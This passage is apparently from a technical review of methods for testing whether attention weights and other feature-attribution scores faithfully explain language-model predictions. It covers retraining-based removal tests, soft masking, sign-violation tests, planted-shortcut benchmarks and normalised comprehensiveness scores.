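The numerator is 14 + 16 + 12 = 42 and the denominator is 20 + 34 + 26 + 16 = 96, so RACU is 44%. Even a perfect ranking would score only 76/96, or 79%, because it would bring accuracy down to 50 at the first step but not before any word is masked. Smaller steps raise this maximum score.

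### How attention scored in recurrent models

Madsen and colleagues applied the test to Jain and Wallace's bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. They compared attention with three gradient-based rankings: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The table gives RACU in per cent, averaged over five random seeds, with 95% intervals for attention.

| Task | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
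|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 66.5 (53.5 to 73.0) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anaemia records | 7.6 (0.8 to 15.5) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| IMDB reviews | 29.8 (26.4 to 34.8) | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 15.7 (13.3 to 18.1) | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 (33.0 to 39.5) | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI stories, one fact | 66.5 (57.3 to 75.7) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
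| bAbI stories, two facts | 75.4 (67.3 to 80.3) | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI stories, three facts | 77.7 (69.6 to 87.3) | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention gave the best ranking, or close to the best, on every task except the film-review sentences. Jain and Wallace reached a much less favourable conclusion about attention with nearly the same models and data. Their correlations also did not predict where attention would do well. Kendall's tau between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on the diabetes records, the anaemia records and the film-review sentences, while the RACU scores for those tasks are 66.5, 7.6 and 15.7 respectively.

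This is partly because tau mostly reflects the many unimportant words, whereas the largest drop in the removal curves usually came from removing the first 10% or 20% of the words. Every method's ranking of the remaining words was noisy.

No other method did better than attention on the anaemia task, so attention's poor score there may be due to the records or the recurrent model. Its 36.5% on SNLI also needs careful interpretation, because it is a share of a gap of at most 11 points. The researchers masked only the premise, and the model scored 78% with the full text and still scored 67% with the whole premise masked.

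The 67% score is odd in itself because, according to the published formulas, the hypothesis reaches this classifier, too, only through the attention weights. When every premise word is masked, the premise vectors differ only because of their positions, so the retrained model could pass on clues from the hypothesis only by choosing which positions to weight. If the formulas are complete, a recurrent SNLI model can learn to encode information about the hypothesis in its attention weights. But the program may also send the hypothesis straight to the classifier, as some models of this type do, in which case the score needs no such explanation.

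Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, but they did not score its attention because they did not settle how to combine its many heads into one ranking. Attention's good scores in the table therefore come only from recurrent models. Gradient-based rankings, which they computed for both architectures, scored very differently on each. Integrated gradients went from −13.9 to 56.7 on SNLI and from 25.9 to −27.9 on the three-fact stories, so there is little reason to expect attention's scores to carry over to RoBERTa.

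### Leaked labels and other costs of retraining

Accuracy sometimes rose as more words were masked, which should be impossible if masking only removes information. This happened because the researchers computed each ranking with respect to the correct label. They had to, because removing words that support a wrong answer would improve the model's score and confuse faithfulness with accuracy. But the choice of words to mask then depends on the label, and a retrained model can use that choice to predict the label.

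Madsen and colleagues explain the leak with the word "and". To put numbers on their example, suppose the word appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. Guessing "positive" whenever it appears, and "negative" otherwise, is right 60% of the time. Now suppose "and" ranks as important only in positive reviews, so we mask it only there. Any review that still contains "and" must be negative. Guessing "negative" for those 40 reviews and "positive" for all the others gives 140 right answers out of 200, or 70%, so masking has made the word more useful for predicting the label.

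Leaks of this kind raise the ranking's curve and lower its score. Madsen and colleagues conclude that leakage can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but never more. If so, leakage can't explain a high score, but it can still distort comparisons, because one method may score lower than another only because it leaks more. RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at 60% masking on the three-fact stories, the same task on which integrated gradients got its score of −27.9.

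A more basic limit is that every point on the curve comes from a different model. With nine masking levels and five seeds, each ranking needs 45 retrained models per dataset, and none of them is the model to be explained. Recursive ROAR therefore measures how well a ranking tends to work for models trained by a given recipe, as its inventors acknowledge. A hospital that used it to check the attention maps of its existing diabetes classifier would learn what to expect on average from classifiers trained the same way. That average may be a poor guide to the hospital's own classifier, since Wiegreffe and Pinter found that retraining alone can greatly change attention on diabetes records.

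### Models trained to accept masks

If the test is distorted because models handle masked text poorly, we can train them to handle it better. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar changed only the fine-tuning of RoBERTa. They left half of the texts in each training batch whole and masked a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, in each of the others. The resulting model can handle a text with any number of tokens masked. They could therefore mask, recompute the ranking and mask again, as in Recursive ROAR, but without retraining, so the curve describes a single model.

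Across 16 datasets, the new models were on average as accurate as ordinary ones on whole texts, but they needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. Training was sometimes unstable on the harder bAbI stories. When every token was masked, the new models did as well as always guessing the most common class, whereas ordinary models had done worse than that.

Training with random masking might not prepare a model for the particular gaps that a ranking produces. The researchers therefore ran a statistical check on each ranking, which compares the model's internal vectors for the masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts and flags any that look out of place. Texts masked by importance passed consistently only when the model had been trained with masks. Passing does not prove that the masked texts resemble the model's training data, but researchers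 who ran earlier removal tests had assumed that they did.

The scores for gradient-based rankings went up. On film-review sentences, RACU for the plain gradient was 40.4%, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR. Leave-one-out importance reached 171.3% when it separated words that supported the label from words that opposed it. Such a ranking can exceed 100% because removing only the supporting words can push the model to the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because it ranks words by the effect of masking them, which is also what the test measures. This is arguably a virtue in a model that handles masks properly, but it makes leave-one-out a hard baseline for attention to beat.

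Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not include attention among the nine rankings they tested. Someone could run the same test on attention after choosing which heads and layers to use. The result would apply to the model trained with masks but might not apply to an ordinary one, because learning to cope with missing words may change which words the model relies on. The researchers believe that this training makes explanations more faithful, but they could not confirm it because the ordinary model has no valid masking test to compare with.

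Their method suits models already trained with masks. Language models that predict the next token usually have no mask token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest adding one during further training, or telling the model in its instructions that parts of the text are redacted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Madsen co-wrote, describes a model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, that was trained from the start to restore randomly masked tokens. The share of tokens masked in training ranges from none to all, so the model learns to treat a mask as a position with no information. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That trade-off is reasonable for developers training a new model, but the approach doesn't help users of existing models.

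### Soft masking

For those models, researchers need a test that works without retraining. Zhao and Aletras proposed one in 2023, and Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, later corrected it. Ordinary removal uses only the order of the scores: the top k words go and the rest stay. Soft masking uses the scores themselves, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities. In Huang and Chan's version, it multiplies each token's input vector by a random number that is either 0 or 1:

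xᵢ′ = eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ = 1 with probability sᵢ

The sufficiency test keeps each token with probability sᵢ, its importance score, so important tokens are kept more often. To test comprehensiveness, the probability is changed to 1 − sᵢ, so important tokens are usually removed.

The effect on the model is the distance between its probabilities for the next token before and after masking. For distributions p and p′, the Hellinger distance is

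H = √{½ [(√p₁ − √p₁′)² + (√p₂ − √p₂′)² + …]}

It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. Let H₀ be the distance when every input vector is zero. The two scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H(keeping important tokens)) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H(removing important tokens) / H₀

Higher is better for both, which reverses the usual direction for sufficiency.

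In Huang and Chan's version of soft masking, each random sample either leaves a token's vector intact or sets it entirely to zero, so the masking is soft only on average over many samples. They present it as a way to reduce the out-of-distribution problem, but it is hard to see why it would, since the model still reads a text with gaps. They concede that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

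### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan did fix a simpler flaw. Methods that give high scores to many tokens keep more of the text, which brings the model's output closer to the original. In a test on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, attention kept 17 words on average, while random scores kept 80 and therefore got a better soft sufficiency score (0.132 compared with 0.052 for attention).

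To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

In a four-word text, one method might give the words scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another might give them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If each score were the probability of keeping that word, the first method would keep 1.2 words on average and the second would keep 3. With π = 0.5, each method's scores are raised to a power α so that both keep 2 words on average. The first set becomes 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35 (α ≈ 0.46), and the second becomes 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27 (α ≈ 2.56). Each method's ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

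With the correction, attention overtook random scores on the IMDB reviews, scoring 0.603 on sufficiency against 0.551. Averaged over five datasets, attention from the last layer scored 0.493 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.427 for random scores, and 0.461 on Mistral-7B, against 0.365. Attention was close to the gradient-based methods, which scored between 0.500 and 0.505 on Llama. Random scores are a weak baseline, however. On one dataset that Huang and Chan plot, most methods beat them only when the model could still read about half to two-thirds of the words.

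The problem of unequal amounts also arises in tests of generated text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) remove whole sentences from a prompt, let the model write a new response, and measure whether it still supports a chosen sentence from the old one. Removing whole sentences leaves the rest grammatical, so the prompt should be less strange than one with scattered gaps. But for each method they keep every sentence with a score above zero. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so attention keeps practically the whole prompt, and the test can't show whether attention ranked the right sentences first.

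Comprehensiveness was also hard to measure in these experiments. Rezaee and colleagues define it as how well the chosen sentence is preserved after inputs are removed, so lower scores are better. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts, the score stayed between 0.42 and 0.65 for all the methods that need no access to the model's internals. They attribute this to the model's ability to fill gaps from memory. Their measure may also contribute, because it uses a second model to judge whether the new text implies or contradicts the old sentence and discards the option "neither", which is the right answer when a biography leaves a fact out.

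### Why comprehensiveness gave a different answer

In Huang and Chan's main test, attention had almost no advantage over random scores on comprehensiveness. The averages hide large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: attention | Llama-3.1-8B: random | Mistral-7B: attention | Mistral-7B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.463 | 0.420 |
| Film-review sentences (SST2) | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.336 | 0.466 |
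| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 1.574 | 1.888 | 0.471 | 0.403 |
| Questions about stories | 0.754 | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.592 |
| Biographies | 0.785 | 0.663 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Average | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.507 | 0.499 |

Attention beat random scores on three of the five datasets with Llama and on four with Mistral. For each model, the result on a single dataset determines which of the two has the higher average. Without the yes/no questions, attention would beat random scores on average with Llama, 0.567 to 0.502.

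The yes/no scores on Llama look suspicious because a value above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the output more than removing all of them. One possible cause is that the model answers "true" to a blank input as well as to many of the real questions. H₀ would then be small, and dividing by it would inflate every score. Whatever the cause, averaging these values with the others gives the yes/no questions far too much influence.

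Attention did better on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It had the highest average sufficiency of the methods tested (0.619, compared with 0.510 for random scores) and the second-highest comprehensiveness (0.416, compared with 0.377 for random scores). Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, had the highest comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan picked the number of layers for Grad-ELLM by its performance on each dataset, an advantage the other methods did not have.

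Huang and Chan also ran an older kind of test on the two smaller models, in which they removed tokens outright, 5% at a time from the top of the ranking, and recorded how often the decision changed. Averaged over the three classification datasets, attention beat random scores on both models (0.276 to 0.231 on Llama and 0.302 to 0.238 on Mistral). On Mistral it also beat every other method. The choice of procedure reversed the result for Mistral on the film-review sentences, where attention lost to random scores under soft masking (0.336 to 0.466) but beat them under outright removal (0.355 to 0.290). Soft masking measures changes in probability and outright removal measures changed decisions, but both are meant to show whether the highlighted words mattered.

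### Recomputing attention or holding it fixed

Removing a word from a transformer's input removes the information in that word and also changes the attention weights on all the other words. In their main test, Huang and Chan let the model recompute its attention, so the scores reflect both effects. In a second version, they reused the attention weights from the original text for the masked one, so the scores reflect only the loss of information.

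| Test, averaged over five datasets | Llama-3.1-8B: attention | Llama-3.1-8B: random | Mistral-7B: attention | Mistral-7B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, recomputed | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| Sufficiency, fixed | 0.569 | 0.482 | 0.542 | 0.476 |
| Comprehensiveness, recomputed | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| Comprehensiveness, fixed | 0.516 | 0.466 | 0.609 | 0.602 |

With fixed weights, attention beats random scores on comprehensiveness for Llama, and the values above 1 on the yes/no questions disappear, which suggests that the changing attention weights had caused them. But a value above 1 now appears on Mistral, where random scores reach 1.031 on the film-review sentences. Attention beats random scores on each of the other four datasets for Mistral. Several gradient-based methods do better than attention when the weights are fixed, and Huang and Chan conclude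 from this that some heavily weighted words have little effect on the output.

Whether to recompute the attention weights after removing an input depends on which claim the map is supposed to support. In the three-token head with the nearly empty start marker, deleting the marker's value but keeping the original weights changes the output only from (1.04, 0.50) to (0.90, 0.50), which shows that the marker supplied very little information. Recomputing the weights changes the output to (3.00, 1.67), which is what the head would produce without the marker.

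To test whether editing the highlighted words would change the output, researchers should let the model recompute its attention, as it would for a real edit. Holding the attention weights fixed is better suited to testing whether the model drew information from those words. However, fixed weights pair the attention pattern of one text with the contents of another, a combination the model would never produce by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to Jain and Wallace's substituted weights on similar grounds.

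## How can one tell whether a test of attention is itself reliable?

The same attention map can pass one removal test and fail another, as happened with Mistral-7B on film-review sentences. We therefore need evidence that a test is reliable before trusting its results on attention. A simple check is to apply the test to other explanation methods and see whether they do any better.

### Agreement with other methods

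Jain and Wallace treated attention's low correlation with gradient and deletion scores as evidence against using it as an explanation. Later researchers, including Mohankumar and colleagues with their diversity LSTM, treated higher correlations as progress. Using correlation this way makes sense only if the methods used for comparison agree with one another.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether they do. They trained a recurrent classifier much like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two single-text and three paired-text datasets. They then compared attention with integrated gradients and four other attribution methods:

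- LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations on the real input with those on a blank one, and traces the differences back to the words.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP adapt integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors.

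The attention scores for DistilBERT come from attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers. The table gives the average Kendall's tau for some of the pairs on IMDB reviews (single texts) and SNLI (paired texts).

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT: IMDB | DistilBERT: SNLI | Recurrent: IMDB | Recurrent: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
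| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

On DistilBERT, few pairs of methods agreed unless one was an adaptation of the other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 to 0.18. On all five datasets, attention agreed with DeepLIFT better than LIME or integrated gradients did. Rejecting attention for its low correlation with DeepLIFT would therefore mean rejecting LIME and integrated gradients too.

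Some arithmetic shows how little a low correlation proves. Suppose there is a true ranking T of the words. Whenever methods A and B put two words in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with T about those words. Counting all the pairs, and ignoring ties, gives

τ(A, T) + τ(B, T) ≤ 1 + τ(A, B)

The rankings from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a Kendall's tau of 0.05 with each other on film-review sentences in DistilBERT, so their correlations with the true ranking can add up to at most 1.05. One method could be perfect and the other almost useless, or both could be mediocre. A low correlation means that at least one ranking is wrong, but it doesn't identify which, and this is also true when one of the methods is attention.

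The recurrent model's results on single texts are harder to dismiss. LIME masks words and integrated gradients uses derivatives, yet their rankings of IMDB words had a tau of 0.65, while attention's rankings had a tau of only about 0.2 with either. LIME and integrated gradients were evidently measuring something in common that attention was not. This may be because attention in this model weights encoded vectors rather than words. LIME and integrated gradients agreed much less on paired texts, with a tau of 0.21 to 0.33.

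Neely and colleagues also show that methods can look similar on a heat map but have almost no correlation. In one film-review sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average tau across all methods was 0.01, because tau counts the unimportant words too. They doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

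Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, and Madsen and colleagues agree. Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit human intuition. That would replace a poor test of whether explanations are faithful to the model with a test of whether people find them plausible.

### Does the top input support the output?

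An explanation can correctly identify the most influential input and still mislead if that input counted against the output. Suppose a restaurant review praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage", and the model classifies the review as negative. If "good" has the highest attention weight, the weight may correctly indicate that the word had a large influence, but "good" is not a reason for the negative classification.

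Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test for this error. Take the input x* whose explanation score w is largest in absolute value, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*)

The explanation fails on that example if w(x*) × ΔC is negative. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention-based explanation fails whenever removing the top input makes the model more confident.

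Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on eight architectures and nine datasets covering six tasks. The architectures included recurrent, convolutional and transformer models, and two of the datasets consisted of questions about images. The researchers averaged the results of three ways of removing an input: deleting it, replacing it with a mask or a vector of zeros, and setting its attention weight to zero. The table gives the failure rates for attention and three variants on three of the datasets. The gradient measures how much the model's confidence would rise if the input received slightly more attention.

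| Explanation score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Attention weights have no sign, so they can't show whether an input counted for or against the answer. Whether it is fair to test them on this depends on the claim. If someone says only that the network used information from the highlighted inputs, finding that one of them counted against the answer doesn't refute the claim. But if a company displays the attention map as the model's reasons for rejecting an applicant, an input that counted in the applicant's favour should not be at the top.

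The two middle rows help separate failures caused by the missing sign from those with other causes. The text classifiers had one attention layer, so multiplying each weight by the sign of its gradient leaves the same word ranked first and only marks it as supporting or opposing the answer. This change alone roughly halved the failures on Yelp and cut them by about a third on AG News.

Multiplying attention weights by the size of the gradient still gives scores that are never negative, but it can change which word ranks first. It halved the failures on Yelp and cut them by three quarters on AG News. Attention therefore failed partly because it ranked the wrong word first, and it is fair to count that error against an unsigned score.

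The low failure rate of attention times gradient is less impressive than it looks. If the other weights stay fixed, setting the weight αᵢ to zero lowers the model's confidence by approximately

αᵢ × ∂p/∂αᵢ

This is exactly the score that the method gives to input i. Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways, one of which was setting weights to zero, so the method was partly predicting the result of its own test.

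The test also ignores the size of the change in confidence. If removing "dull" raises the model's confidence only from 0.9000 to 0.9001 because "tedious" still supports the same verdict, attention fails the test just as it would if confidence had risen by 0.3. Some of the 31% may be noise of this kind. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring changes in confidence is a limitation, and that biases in the model can affect the results.

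Liu and colleagues found errors that the usual tests miss. They grouped examples by how often the explanation failed the sign test, then compared the groups on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other standard measures. The scores barely differed, even between examples that never failed and those that always did. In two of the image models, attention failed the sign test about 40% of the time but matched or beat attention times gradient on sufficiency. Liu and colleagues suggest that the usual tests hide an error at the top of the ranking because they average over the removal of many inputs, most of which do support the answer.

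Signed scores can have the wrong sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to 116 features inside a model, then changed each feature's strength while the model was running. With a linear classifier, the size of the scores correlated moderately with the size of the effects (0.26), but the scores predicted the direction of the effects no better than chance (a correlation of −0.05).

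### Images in which the relevant object is known

In the tests so far, nobody knew which inputs the model had really used. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried to remove that uncertainty with computer-generated scenes. Each of their 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because a program drew the scene, it also knows which pixels belong to the sphere, and a good explanation should highlight them. One of their two scores is the share of the total importance that falls on the right object:

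mass accuracy = importance inside the object / importance in the whole image

Ten explanation methods were tested on a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The best, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. It had an average mass accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for plain gradients.

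These scores depended heavily on the settings. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when Arras and colleagues used a black image as the blank input instead of one in the dataset's average colour. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the blank input, so with a black input the empty grey background can receive importance. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the benchmark itself, which someone explaining a real photograph could not do.

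The ten methods did not include attention because the network has no attention layer. For a model that has one, mass accuracy would be the share of attention on the right object. An attention sink in the background would lower this score, even if the sink's value vector were close to zero.

The test assumes that the model relies on the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with questions about colour, which the model can answer only from the object itself, and the results hardly changed. For harder questions, such as how many other objects are the same size as a given sphere, they could not define a single correct mask, so they made several, each based on a different assumption about which objects matter.

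### Shortcuts planted in real text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, brought known answers to ordinary text by planting clues in it. They took a dataset such as IMDB reviews and added 20% more examples, made by inserting invented tokens into existing reviews and setting the label by those tokens alone. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token that gives away the label;
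- a token that gives away the label only if a second token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order gives away the label.

They then had to show that the model used the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on new texts with planted shortcuts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could predict the label. A correct explanation should therefore rank the shortcut tokens highest, and an explanation's precision is the share of these tokens that it ranks at the top.

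| Explanation method, IMDB reviews | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | recurrent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Length of gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | recurrent | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | recurrent | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

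All three methods found the single token in the recurrent model every time, but none did so consistently when the shortcut had two tokens. The method that worked best on BERT was among the worst on the recurrent model's two-token shortcuts. Other researchers had considered this method unsuitable because it uses only the length of the gradient, so its scores have no sign. Evidently, a method can find a shortcut without signed scores, although it would need them to show which label the shortcut favours.

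Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, and each of their results comes from a single trained model.

### How attention did on a planted clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so only the articles could help to predict a review's label.

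The random labels make the test trustworthy. An earlier test used images of dogs and birds with a clue planted in the background, but Zhou and colleagues found that a model could also do well by looking only at the animal, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right. To prevent this, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so that a model that ignores the planted clue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%, and the chance that such a model would classify 97% of 1,000 test reviews correctly is far below one in 10²⁰⁰.

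Their recurrent model, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's, was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

In two further datasets, the articles in one half of each review revealed the label and those in the other half were useless. The table gives averages over 11 training runs for each dataset, with standard deviations for the attention on the useful articles.

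| Dataset | Useful articles: share of words | Useful articles: share of attention | Useless articles: share of words | Useless articles: share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles useful | 7.9% | 10.3% (± 2.4) | none | none |
| First half useful | 4.1% | 15.9% (± 25.7) | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Second half useful | 3.8% | 12.0% (± 8.4) | 4.1% | 12.6% |

Retraining the same model could change the attention map completely. In one run, attention fell only on the useful articles, but this did not happen in later runs. In the last dataset, the useless articles received about as much attention as the useful ones. A person looking for the flaw in the data would probably have missed it.

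Zhou and colleagues showed that the task was possible by also testing rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. On the reviews in which all articles were useful, these models selected articles almost perfectly, with one exception. Methods other than attention also fail such tests. When Zhou and colleagues planted artefacts in bird photographs, none of five common heat-map methods reliably put most of the importance on them.

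The encoder may again have caused part of attention's failure, because it can pass the clue in a single article to every later position. Erasing vectors at the attention layer, as Serrano and Smith did, would help show whether this happened.

If a planted word appears only in positive reviews, a model can answer "negative" because the word is missing, and no attention map can highlight a missing word. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each label its own grammatical article.

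### Why success on planted clues may not transfer

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers explain a real model, they train a similar one on data with a planted clue and check that their explanation method finds it. If the method misses the clue, that is a good reason for concern, since the clue is far simpler than most real evidence, but a success is harder to interpret.

Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests, but warn that a model may behave differently on texts without a shortcut. When a text contains the planted token, the model can ignore everything else. In an ordinary review, the evidence may be spread over a dozen words that modify one another, and a method that reliably finds a single token may fail to find them. The drop in performance when Bastings and colleagues went from one planted token to two is a mild version of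 the same problem.

A method that does better than another on one test with known answers can also do worse on a second such test. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) compared two related methods for image classifiers. One uses a pattern computed over the whole training set, and the other also uses the gradient for the image being explained. The second method did better when the clue was always at the same pixels (0.314 compared with 0.235), but the first did better on a task built from the CLEVR-XAI scenes. The paper attributes the reversal to where the useful information tends to appear in the images.

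In transformers, a planted clue may be easier to find in a few heads than in the whole model. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found that shortcuts can change both the attention patterns of heads and what those heads contribute to the answer. The paper's detection method identifies the relevant heads and then combines their attention weights with the content each head moves. If such a method passes a test, the result does not show that attention weights alone are reliable.

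### Why removal scores are not comparable between models

Cases with known answers also reveal a flaw in comprehensiveness. Researchers often use this metric to argue that explanations are more faithful for one model than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (*Normalized AOPC*, 2024) found eleven papers at leading conferences and journals that make such comparisons. They also showed that the comparisons can be wrong even when the explanations are perfect.

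They use a common version of the score, which removes the inputs one at a time from the top of the ranking and averages the drop in output over all N steps:

score = (drop after 1 removal + drop after 2 removals + … + drop after N removals) / N

Take two linear models, each with four inputs that are all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1.0, and the importance of each input is its coefficient. Removing an input sets it to 0. For f₁, the correct order removes x₄, then x₂, x₁ and x₃, so the total drop in output after each removal is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The table also shows the correct order for f₂, a wrong order that puts x₄ before x₃, and the reverse of each correct order.

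| Model and ranking | Drops after each removal | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, correct | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| f₁, reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| f₂, correct | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| f₂, top two swapped | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.77 |
| f₂, reversed | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

A ranking that misidentifies the most important input of f₂ scores 0.775, while a perfect ranking for f₁ scores only 0.75. The score is higher for f₂ because that model relies mainly on one input.

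Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for the same model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the faulty ranking of f₂, this gives (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or 0.77. The perfect ranking of f₁ now correctly gets 1.00.

The score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs only one of two inputs, such as "dull" or "tedious", with a model that needs both. Rankings can score between 0.325 and 0.6 for the first model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the second. The worst possible explanation of the second model therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

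Real models differ as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues applied the correction to eight explanation methods, including attention from the last layer, on twelve transformer models. It often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it seldom changed the order of the methods within a model. On AG News, for example, the rankings of models before and after the correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for comprehensiveness, while the rankings of methods had a tau of 0.90. A finding that attention does worse than integrated gradients on one model will therefore probably hold after the correction, but any claim that attention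 explains one model better than another needs the correction, even if the two models differ only in their random seed.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the words can be removed, and a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues build up the order one word at a time and keep only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough for most datasets and took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, but AG News required a thousand. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses a correction that takes less computation, dividing the score by the model's original output. This would not help with f₁ and f₂, because both output 1.0 and dividing by 1.0 leaves their scores unchanged.

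Normalising does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either, and may make it worse. A search for the order that lowers the output fastest can succeed by finding a garbled text that confuses the model. This would raise the upper limit and make a good explanation look worse than it is.

### Tests that disagree, and tests that anyone can pass

On certain models, no explanation can pass some tests. Sensitivity-n, for example, requires the scores of any group of inputs to add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. Edin and colleagues point out that this is impossible if either of two inputs is enough for an output of 1. Removing one changes nothing, so each must score 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores must add up to 1. Every explanation, even a correct one, would therefore fail on the "dull" and "tedious" review.

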